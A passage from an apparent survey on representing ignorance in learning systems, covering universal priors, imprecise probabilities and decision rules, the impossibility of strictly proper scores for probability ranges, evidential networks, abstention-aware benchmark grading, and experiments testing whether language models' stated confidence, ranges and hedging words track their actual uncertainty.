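The training method can also favor some solutions over others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent, the usual training method, with a random choice among all the weight settings that fit the training images. It estimated the result of the random choice with a sampling method from physics. Gradient descent did better on new images, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. The network's design therefore seems to explain more of its success, and the training method less, as data become more plentiful.

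A preference for simple functions can also hinder learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, prefer simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

### Universal priors

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that prefers data with short descriptions. As Lattimore and Hutter define it, the weight of a string x is

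$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x on a chosen universal computer, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The formula also gives the probability that the computer will print x if its program comes from tossing a fair coin. So the universal prior is also a form of indifference, but over the bits of a program instead of the bits of the data.

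*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that learning provably works if one prefers the simplest theory that fits and assumes that the world tends to be structured. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm beats random guessing on average when problems come from the universal prior, but they call this result extremely weak. No program can compute the prior exactly, so a real system could only approximate it.

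The weights also depend on the chosen computer. In an ordinary programming language, "the sky is blue until tonight and green afterwards" needs a longer program than "the sky is always blue" because it has to specify the date. If that takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of its rival. But one could build a computer with a special instruction for switching colours tonight, which would make its program the shorter one. Both hypotheses predict blue skies until tonight, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their weights from the one set by the choice of computer.

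Defenders of universal priors point out that switching computers changes the complexity of any string, whatever its length, by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference matters relatively little with enough data, but Lattimore and Hutter accept that it can be fairly large for short strings. They also note that Solomonoff's method limits the total number of errors in predicting a sequence that follows a fixed rule, but not when the errors occur. The limit is therefore little help to someone who wants to predict tomorrow's sky.

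### What a learner has to assume

None of this counts against giving heads 50% on the first toss. A system can treat heads and tails exactly alike and still learn quickly, as it does with the flat prior over α. But it can't learn if it is neutral about how one toss bears on another. It has to assume some resemblance between the cases it has seen and the ones it hasn't, such as a stable proportion of heads or a simple rule that covers both.

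The system also needs a rule for how much evidence should change its beliefs. A single prior sets this through its imaginary counts, and Walley's model sets it through s. If observations are fallible, the system has to limit how readily it treats them as errors. It can revise some of these assumptions later, but only by relying on others.

Even a sensible preference for simplicity doesn't help if the examples are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label for each string is its first digit. If the system trains on the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. A system trained on randomly chosen strings would probably have found the right rule. So a learning system also needs some reason to think the examples it has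 seen are a fair guide to the others.

A system could still report a range of 0 to 1 before it has any evidence. But if it updates by Bayes' theorem, it needs more than that range in order to learn, and the report would leave out the assumptions that determine what it will believe after the first few observations.

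## Whether a report of ignorance can guide action and be scored fairly

People use a system's reports to choose actions, and designers score those reports to train or compare systems. Both are easier when the report is a single probability than when it is a set of probabilities. With a single probability, people can calculate which action has the best average payoff, and designers can use a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports.

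### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg asked in 1961 how people would bet on a draw from such an urn. Each of these bets pays the same prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

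Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no single probability distribution fits both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

Assigning the colours equal probabilities doesn't explain the choices of people who dislike the unknown proportion. It allows them to pick I and IV, because it makes I and II equally good, and III and IV equally good. But it also implies that they would switch from red to blue for an extra penny, and they often wouldn't.

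A credal set can explain the choices. If it includes every possible proportion of blue to yellow, then someone who picks the bet with the higher minimum chance of winning will choose I (1/3 against 0) and IV (2/3 against 1/3). The set has to represent real indecision, rather than an exact probability for blue that people find hard to state, because no single probability distribution fits both choices.

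The urn example shows that a preference for known chances is coherent and fairly common, but not that it is rational or that an ignorant system ought to have it. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people choose this way out of a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. Some experiments have also found the preference to be rarer than the literature usually assumes.

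### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that wide ranges lead to bad decisions when choices come one after another. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you Bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. After you decide, they offer you Bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know all this in advance, care only about the money, and learn nothing about the weather between the offers.

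Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But with your range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems permissible to refuse A, and then permissible to refuse B, which leaves you with nothing.

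Whether this can happen depends on how the range guides choice. Two of the best-known rules are:

- *Maximin*: choose the option whose lowest expected value, over all members of the credal set, is highest.
- *E-admissibility*: choose any option that at least one member of the set considers best.

If you could choose among all four combinations at once, the rules would give these results:

| Choice | Rain | Dry | Lowest expected value | Best if the probability of rain is |
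|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | never |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 | 10–40% |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | 60–80% |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | 40–60% |

When the two bets are considered together, maximin selects both, and E-admissibility allows A, B or both but rules out refusing both. So the problem comes entirely from making the decisions separately. Under E-admissibility, a member that assigns rain a probability of 80% can justify refusing A, and a different member, which assigns it 10%, can then justify refusing B.

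Maximin avoids this if you think ahead. If you accept A, adding B guarantees $5, while stopping there has a lowest expected value of −$5, so you would add B. If you refuse A, B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, so you would refuse it too and end up with $0. Since accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, you accept. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that maximin always takes at least one bet, whatever the range, provided that people know they will remember the first choice, keep the same range and choose rationally the second time. These assumptions don't solve the problem for E-admissibility.

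Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that maximin escapes the argument, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Roger White's painted coin can illustrate this. Before you see which label landed face up, the probability of heads is exactly 50%, and afterwards it ranges from 0 to 100%. Suppose you must choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 on heads. Without looking, you would take the ticket, which is worth $50. If you looked, the ticket's lowest expected value would fall to zero and you would take the $40. Under maximin, you should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 to avoid looking.

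One of several other rules Elga considered values every bet at the midpoint of the range, so a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. Elga finds it strange that evidence too thin to fix an exact probability should fix an exact price. Maximin seems open to a similar complaint, because it sets an exact maximum buying price of $10 for that ticket and an exact minimum selling price of $80.

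Another proposal is that refusing A should narrow your range to 60–80%, so that you will then accept B. That would mean changing your mind about the weather because you turned down a bet. You could instead plan to take B after refusing A, and stick to the plan. Elga objects that when you are offered B, it has the same consequences whether or not you were offered A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. This objection has less force for a program than for a person, because the program's designer can compare whole sequences of choices, as in the table, and build the program to follow the best one.

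Other philosophers deny that refusing both bets is a mistake. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they accept rules that permit, but do not require, refusing both bets. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets correctly, then constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for advocates of credal sets to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley later found that Sud's rule and two others have problems with a version of Ellsberg's urn.

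Elga has not shown that credal sets make sensible action impossible, but a range of probabilities alone doesn't determine what to do. A system also needs a decision rule, which can matter as much as the range, so two systems that both report 10–80% may behave quite differently.

### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

Even the simplest scores are hard to apply fairly to a range of probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a version of the Brier score that always uses the more favourable end of the range. If a forecaster reports a lower probability p and an upper probability q for rain, the penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. A report of 20–80% receives a penalty of 0.04 either way. A report of 0–100% receives no penalty, so every forecaster gets the best score by reporting it, however much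 they know. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore compare a forecast only with rivals that are at least as precise.

One might try to fix the score by penalizing vagueness. A report of 0–100% could receive a fixed penalty, c, whatever the outcome. An exact report of 50% also receives a fixed penalty, 0.25, under the single-term Brier score.

- If c is below 0.25, someone who knows that a coin is fair scores better by claiming total ignorance.
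- If c is above 0.25, someone who is totally ignorant is certain to score better by reporting 50%.
- If c is exactly 0.25, the two reports always score the same, so the score gives no reason to distinguish them.

Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for ranges. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a version of this for credal sets. They call a score strictly proper if, compared with any other report, the honest report has an expected score that is at least as good under every distribution in the forecaster's set and better under at least one.

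No score meets this standard. Suppose a forecaster's set is vacuous, so it includes a 70% probability of rain. Under that probability, the expected score of the vacuous report must be at least as good as that of "70%". But for a forecaster who believes only 70%, the expected score of "70%" must be better than that of the vacuous report. Both requirements compare the same two reports under the same probability, so they can't both hold. Singh and colleagues add that if strictness is not required, the only scores left are those that don't depend on the report.

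Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler, and separately Miriam Schoenfield, reached similar conclusions about scores that change continuously with the forecast. Continuity guarantees that some exact forecast gets the same penalty as a given range if it rains, as long as the range's penalty is no larger than that of the worst exact forecast. If that exact forecast's penalty is also no larger than the range's when it stays dry, nobody loses by reporting it instead, so the score gives no reason to report the range. If its penalty when dry is larger, a person who believes the exact forecast will expect the range to do better, so the score rewards false vagueness.

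These theorems leave open whether ranges are rational as beliefs. They rule out one way of testing them, in which a forecaster receives a single number as a score and has no other guidance on how to weigh the possible results. The proposed solutions change one of those conditions.

### Ways of eliciting a range

Seidenfeld and colleagues replaced the single number with a list of numbers and compared lists in dictionary order. They showed that such a score can be strictly proper for forecasters who use maximin, or E-admissibility with maximin as a further test. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler kept the single number and proposed a weaker requirement than strict propriety. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, looks at the bets a forecaster with a given credal set would endorse and averages two kinds of error: endorsing bets that turn out badly and failing to endorse bets that turn out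 well. In machine learning, Manchingal grades a credal set by combining its distance from the right answer with its size. The weight on size, which somebody has to choose, works like the charge c in the rain example.

Another approach keeps the ordinary scoring rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which exact forecasts a person with a credal set would find acceptable under a strictly proper score. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. Someone whose probability of rain ranges from 20% to 40% would accept only forecasts in that range. The method recovers the whole range only if the person lists every acceptable forecast, but the score applies to one forecast at a time and gives no extra credit for a complete list.

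Under maximin, the same person names just one number. For the Brier score, it is the probability in the range closest to 50%, so someone with a range of 20–40% says 40%, and someone who is completely ignorant says 50%. Schervish and colleagues also give another strictly proper score, under which the ignorant forecaster says 57.7%. Its penalties are 1 − 3f² + 2f³ if it rains and 2f³ if it doesn't, where f is the forecast. A cautious forecaster's report of 50% may therefore depend more on the scoring rule than on the chance of rain.

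Singh and colleagues add a decision-maker who acts on the forecast and gives the forecaster a share of the proceeds. To act on a range, the decision-maker has to combine its ends, for example by averaging them. If the forecaster knows the decision-maker will use the plain average, reports of 20–60%, 30–50% and exactly 40% all lead to the same action and the same payment, so the forecaster has no reason to report the width honestly.

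Their solution is to choose the weights at random after the report. Suppose the forecaster's true range is 20–60%, and the draw puts three quarters of the weight on the lower end. An honest report leads the decision-maker to act on 30%. A report of 30–50% would have led to 35%, which the forecaster would consider wrong because the same weights applied to 20–60% give 30%. Since any weights might be drawn, only the honest range gives the right probability every time. Singh and colleagues prove that this makes truthful reporting strictly best.

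The proof assumes that forecasters judge their own prospects with whatever weights the decision-maker draws, which a forecaster with a fixed habit of caution might not do. The decision also has to be fine-grained enough for different probabilities to lead to different actions. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is too coarse, since most people would carry one at both a 60% and a 70% chance of rain.

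Singh and colleagues compare their scheme with earlier work by Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, which also included a decision-maker, but one who always prepares for the worst case. Fröhlich and Williamson's score is proper but not strictly proper. They also found that good scores and good calibration go together for exact forecasts, but not always for imprecise ones.

### Networks that report a distribution over distributions

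Machine-learning researchers ran into a similar problem with evidential networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single set of probabilities. Designers hope the network will learn from training when to output a flat distribution, with parameters such as (1, 1, 1, 1), and when to output a concentrated one, with parameters such as (100, 100, 100, 100).

One common loss, the log loss of the average probabilities, can't teach this, because it is 1.386 for both outputs. The other common approach takes the log loss first and then averages it over the distribution Q:

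$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\left[-\ln p_y\right]$$

Here y is the option that turned out to be right. The flat distribution now has a loss of 1.833 and the concentrated one a loss of 1.390, whichever option is right. The flat distribution's loss is higher because it includes many sets of probabilities that give the right answer almost no chance, and the logarithm makes the loss for those sets very large. Concentrating the distribution even further lowers the loss towards 1.386, so this training pushes a network to report certainty about the probabilities, whether or not it has the evidence.

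Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proved in 2022 that the usual losses for such networks don't reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty. In 2023 they extended the result to a much wider class of losses and concluded that proper scoring rules seem to have no counterpart for distributions over distributions.

Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight λ for each training example. If option k is correct for a fraction f_k of the examples with a given input, a sufficiently flexible network minimises its loss with the parameters

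$$1 + \frac{f_k}{\lambda}$$

These add up to K + 1/λ for K options. With four options and λ = 0.01, the network reports a total of 104 units of evidence whether it has seen ten such examples or ten million, so the total reflects the designer's choice of λ rather than what the network has learned.

The outcome of a coin toss depends on the coin and not on how much anyone knows about it, so scoring a single toss can test a 50% forecast but not the ignorance behind it. Scoring a joint forecast of two tosses of the same coin can test that ignorance. Someone with a flat prior over the coin's bias gives two heads a probability of 1/3, while someone who knows that the coin is fair gives it 1/4. The first person expects a log loss of 1.330 from an honest joint forecast and 1.386 from pretending to know that the coin is fair, so an ordinary proper score rewards the honest report of ignorance. But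 most training sets contain only one label for each input.

The debate was still open in 2026. Chau and colleagues list evidential networks in their lecture slides alongside Bayesian networks, ensembles and credal sets, and warn that all such methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true amount of uncertainty. It isn't even clear how to measure the uncertainty in a given distribution. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty takes the entropy of the average probabilities and subtracts the average entropy. It gives these values for three beliefs about a coin:

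| Belief about the coin | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|
| It is fair | 0 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 0.193 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 0.693 |

The third person has ruled out all but two biases, yet gets the highest value. This is defensible, since a single toss would tell that person everything, but the measure clearly doesn't measure general ignorance. Chau and colleagues present the question of when epistemic uncertainty should be highest as part of the criticism of this approach.

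In practice, researchers test whether a system's uncertainty is useful by letting it skip the cases it is least sure of and checking whether it does better on the rest, or by checking whether it can recognise inputs unlike its training data. These tests matter to anyone deploying the system, but they mostly depend on how it ranks cases by uncertainty, so the results would be the same if it reported ten times as much uncertainty about everything.

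### When guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models use a much simpler grade, giving one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a wrong answer costs c points instead. Answering then earns

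$$p - c\,(1 - p)$$

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. On a question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes a blind guess worth exactly nothing.

For example, suppose a system knows the answers to 60 out of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses, it will get about ten of those right and 30 wrong:

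| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesses on 40 | Says "I don't know" on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers helps to explain why language models keep making things up, since developers train and select models to do well on tests that reward guessing. They proposed that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, for example, a threshold of 75% goes with a penalty of 3 points. A system can then work out when to abstain without guessing how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

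This kind of grading is fair in a limited sense. It gives a system a reason to abstain exactly when its confidence is below the threshold. But with a threshold of 75%, it doesn't distinguish 76% confidence from 99%, or uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. A system that knows everything about a fair die should still abstain when asked which face it will show. "I don't know" on such a test means only that no answer is likely enough to be worth the risk.

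Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the large majority gave no credit for abstaining. These included the academic knowledge tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which also measures calibration, but separately from its main score. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, so answering raises a system's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident.

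## How to judge whether an AI system's uncertainty is honest

A test that gives credit for "I don't know" doesn't check why a system gave that answer. The system may have no evidence, the outcome may be a matter of chance, or training may have taught the system to hedge. People who ask for honest uncertainty can also mean three different things by it:

- *Calibration* concerns how well the system's probabilities match what happens over many cases.
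- *Faithfulness* concerns the system itself. A *faithful report* matches the uncertainty shown in the system's other behaviour and internal states.
- *Proportion* concerns the evidence. The system should be as confident as its evidence supports, and no more.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a model faithful if, when asked the same question again, it is likely to repeat an answer it claimed to be confident in and likely to contradict one it claimed to be unsure of. They argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than accuracy, because a model only has to detect its own state, not know whether that state corresponds to the truth.

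A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but gives the same answer every time to some questions and conflicting answers to others. It is calibrated but not faithful, because its stated confidence doesn't reflect how consistent its answers are. If a model has learned a popular misconception, repeats it every time and expresses certainty, it is faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes".

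If a classifier gives every patient a 1% chance of illness even when some scans show clear signs of it, its uncertainty is not in proportion to the evidence. It is still calibrated if 1% of patients are ill, and it may also be faithful, because it has no internal estimate that differs from the one it reports.

Proportion between confidence and evidence is the hardest standard to apply to an ignorant system, because the rival accounts differ on how much confidence is justified without evidence. For four options, the principle of indifference gives each a probability of 25%, while Walley's model gives each a range of 0 to 100%. There is more agreement about how a system's reported uncertainty should change with new evidence. Any system that learns has to respond to relevant evidence, and it should generally respond more when it started with little. It is therefore easier to test how a system's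 reported uncertainty changes than to judge whether it was right at the start.

### A calibrated report that shows no knowledge

A system can be perfectly calibrated without understanding the questions it answers. Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, and A, B, C and D are each correct 100 times. If a system gives 25% to every option on every question, it states that probability 1,600 times, and 400 of those options are correct, which is exactly 25%.

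(Pooled over all the options, this would hold on an unbalanced test too, because every question has exactly one correct answer. The balance matters only to someone who checks each letter separately. If C were correct on 40% of questions, the reports of 25% for C would be too low.)

Now suppose another system knows the answers to 200 of the questions and nothing about the rest. It gives 100% to the correct option on the questions it knows and 25% to each option on the others. This system is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't distinguish it from the system that knows nothing. Log loss can, since it averages 0.693 for the system that knows half the answers and 1.386 for the other.

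AUROC, the pair-ranking measure from earlier sections, also shows the difference. It compares the system's confidence in one right and one wrong answer, counting ties as half. The system that always states 25% scores 50%, the same as guessing. If the better-informed system picks at random on the 200 questions it doesn't know, it gets 50 of them right and scores 90%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Yona and colleagues collected published results on factual questions and found that confidence typically ranked 70–85% of pairs correctly. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and ranked 71% of pairs correctly. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct answers. A model that ranked 85% of pairs correctly would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

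### Four explanations for the same answer

Someone who sees a single report of 25% for each of four options can't tell which of these produced it:

- **Known chance.** The question is where a spinner with four equal sectors will stop.
- **No information.** The question is which of four villages has the oldest church, and the system knows nothing about any of them.
- **An ambiguous question.** The question is which team won the cup, in a year when four teams each won a different cup.
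- **A trained habit.** The system would name the same village every time if pressed, but training has taught it to hedge on such questions.

Yona and colleagues similarly argue that one confidence score isn't enough. A user should respond differently to "It depends on what you meant" than to "I do not recall," even if the model is equally unsure in both cases.

Training can give a model a habit of hedging. Developers use a fixed set of examples to teach models to express doubt, but what a model knows varies between models and changes during training. If an example teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about a fact it does know, the model learns to claim uncertainty it doesn't have. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

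Habits can also make a model sound too confident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, although neither is evidence about the answer.

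### Tests that separate the explanations

Five tests can help distinguish these explanations. The table gives the expected result of each test under each explanation.

| Test | Known chance | No information | Ambiguous question | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split one option in two | The other three stay at 25% | The others may fall to 20% | The other three stay at 25% | The others probably fall to 20% |
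| Add evidence | Earlier spins change nothing | The report moves quickly | Only a clarification helps | The report hardly moves |
| Ask the question repeatedly | Any pattern is possible | Answers vary, unless the system has a favourite guess | Answers vary with the reading | The same answer nearly every time |
| Ask for a range | Narrow, around 25% | Wide | Narrow, if the system knows how often people mean each cup | Much the same width for every question |
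| Compare with a known-fair case | No difference | Same 25%, but a wider range and faster movement | Differs once someone clarifies the question | No difference, even where there should be one |

**Splitting and rewording.** Suppose a spinner has four equal sectors, and someone lists one of them as two outcomes, "its left half" and "its right half". Each half should get 12.5%, and the other sectors should stay at 25%. Now suppose a list of four villages is changed so that one village's two old churches appear as separate entries. A system that spreads its probability evenly over the entries will give each of the five 20%. The fall from 25% to 20% for the other villages shows that their probability depended on the number of entries in the list. However, splitting can't distinguish ignorance from a habit of hedging evenly.

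Rewording the question is a stricter test. "Which church is the oldest?" and "Which church was built first?" have the same possible answers, so a change in the system's probabilities can't reflect a different estimate of the churches' ages.

One test is to add evidence and see whether the system's confidence changes as it should. If a spinner with four equal sectors lands on A three times in a row, the probability of A on the next spin is still 25%. If the sizes of the four sectors are unknown, a system with a flat prior over them should now give A 4/7, or 57%. For the villages, a page from a guidebook might settle the question. For the ambiguous cup, more match reports won't help, but "I mean the women's cup" will. If a system's answers improve with evidence but its stated confidence stays the same, it is likely stating that confidence out of habit. A good test also tries irrelevant text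 of the same length in place of the evidence, to check that the system isn't just responding to a longer prompt.

**Comparing stated and sampled frequencies.** If a system gives each of four villages a 25% chance and its answers follow those odds, five answers in a row will all match only once in 256 sets of five. Five identical answers are therefore good evidence that the stated 25% doesn't reflect how the system answers, unless it is repeating a default guess.

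That exception is a weakness in using repeated answers to define faithfulness, because the answers a system tends to give may not match the probability it assigns to each option. A model that always picks option C when guessing looks as certain as one that has learned the answer is C. Training can produce such preferences, as the experiments on fallback to base rates showed. Shuffling the options helps with a preference for a letter, but not with one for a familiar name. A system that assigns equal probability to every outcome of a fair spinner might also answer "A" every time, because no other answer is more likely to be right.

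The most direct test is a variation on the problem of the two coins. A tester describes two spinners, one with four equal sectors and one with four sectors of unknown sizes, and asks for the probability that each lands on A, along with a range. A system can reasonably answer 25% for both, but its range should be wider for the unknown spinner, and the results of earlier spins should change only that spinner's probability. If the system treats the two spinners alike on every test, its reports don't reflect the difference in what it knows. Since language models have read many textbook discussions of fair and unknown coins, the tester should also use less familiar cases, where the model can't just repeat the expected reply.

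### Shifted letters and stated ranges

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) combined two of these tests in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They gave a language model more and more evidence and compared a single stated confidence with a stated range.

GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule from pairs of strings and apply it to a new string. The rule had three steps:

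1. Move each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR.
2. Move the last letter to the front, which gives RNCCY.
3. Change each letter to lower case with a fixed probability, which might give RnCCy.

The grading ignored capitals. The number of example pairs therefore controlled how much the model could know about the rule, while the random capitals added noise that more examples could not remove. For each number of examples, Yang and colleagues ran the task 25 times, using five sets of examples with five random seeds each.

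In the single-number prompt, the researchers asked the model how confident it was in its answer and subtracted that number from 1 to get an uncertainty score. In the range prompt, they asked it for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one, and used the width of the range as the score.

With the noise fixed at 25%, the researchers increased the number of examples from 0 to 80. The model's ranges narrowed as its errors fell, but the uncertainty score from the single number stayed high. The researchers then fixed the number of examples at 80 and raised the noise from 0 to 50%. This time the score rose roughly in line with the noise, while the width of the ranges hardly changed. The width therefore reflected how much the model had learned, and the score mostly reflected noise.

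The single number was less clearly wrong. With 25% noise, even a system that has learned the rule perfectly has at most a 32% chance of getting every capital right in a four-letter string. If GPT-5-mini treated capitals as part of a correct answer, its low confidence was reasonable. But someone who sees only the low number can't tell whether it reflects uncertainty about the rule or about the capitals, which is a reason to ask about them separately.

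For a question with several options, Yang and colleagues also combine the ranges into one score:

$$1 - \sum_y \underline{P}(y)$$

This score is the share of probability that the model hasn't committed to any one option. If the lower probability for each of four options is 25%, the score is 0. If each is 5%, the score is 0.8. A fair spinner and four unknown villages should therefore get very different scores, even though a model that gave only one probability per option would give 25% in both cases.

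#### Results on real questions

The researchers then tested whether the width of the range for a model's chosen answer could predict errors on ordinary questions. They used 200 questions at a time from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from the unambiguous parts of two sets of open-ended questions. The table shows how many random pairs of one right and one wrong answer each score ranked correctly:

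| Questions | GPT-5, single number | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single number | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.9% | 86.2% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| MAQA | 75.8% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| AmbigQA | 77.6% | 77.1% | 66.9% | 71.3% |

Ranges clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5, the gain on MMLU-Pro was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and on AmbigQA ranges did slightly worse than the single number.

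Part of Gemini's improvement may come from considering every option, which the range prompt requires, whereas the single-number prompt covers only the answer the model has chosen. In another method, the model gave its four most likely answers with a confidence for each, and only the confidence in the top one was used. On MMLU-Pro, this method scored 76.5% for Gemini, a gain more than half as large as the one from ranges, and 87.3% for GPT-5, which was better than GPT-5's score with ranges.

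The width of a confidence range also doesn't show how high the confidence is. Ranges of 50–54% and 95–99% are equally narrow, but an answer with the first range is much more likely to be wrong. Width can predict errors only if models tend to give wider ranges to answers they are more likely to get wrong.

On AmbigQA, the model usually chose the option whose probability range had the highest lower bound. This rule matched its choices better than picking the option with the highest single probability estimate, which is some evidence that the ranges reflect whatever guides the model's choices.

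Yang and colleagues needed a different prompt to detect ambiguity. They asked the models to price a bet on each answer, with prices adding up to $1, and used the entropy of the prices as the score. This was the best of their methods at detecting questions with more than one correct answer. On MAQA, it also beat asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

#### A range is also an output

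A stated range is text the model generates, just like a stated 25%. A model could learn to write "10–90%" whenever a question looks difficult, regardless of what it knows. Tests that rank pairs wouldn't reveal exaggerated widths because, as with evidential networks, they depend only on the order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model understands the prompts and reports its uncertainty roughly rationally, and that nobody can fully verify this.

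Ranges therefore need testing too. A model that gives 5–95% for one question and 45–55% for another should usually revise its estimate more on the first when it gets equally strong evidence about both. If it doesn't, the widths probably don't reflect its actual uncertainty. The ranges of the credal language models described earlier are harder to fake because they come from disagreement between several versions of a model.

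### Whether words such as "likely" track confidence

Chatbots usually express doubt in words such as "likely" or "possibly". These words are informative only if the reader knows what they mean and the model uses them consistently.

Models mostly give words such as "possible" the same meanings as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though people also disagree widely with one another about that word. The researchers also asked each model to turn random numbers into words, and then turned the words back into numbers. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did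 no better than chance.

A model may know what "likely" means and still use it at the wrong time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. For every sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, they put the model's confidence in the sentence at 80%. They then calculated the average confidence behind each hedging word. This method allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it uses the word consistently.

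Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a word such as "probably" predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A reader who has learned how confident a model is when it says "probably" about history can't safely assume the same level of confidence when it says "probably" about medicine.

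The hedging words also had similar average confidence levels, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 100%. For most models, the order of the words by average confidence was similar across sets of questions, partly because sentences without a hedge usually came near the top. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The models' wording was a better guide to whether they had some doubt than to how much they had.

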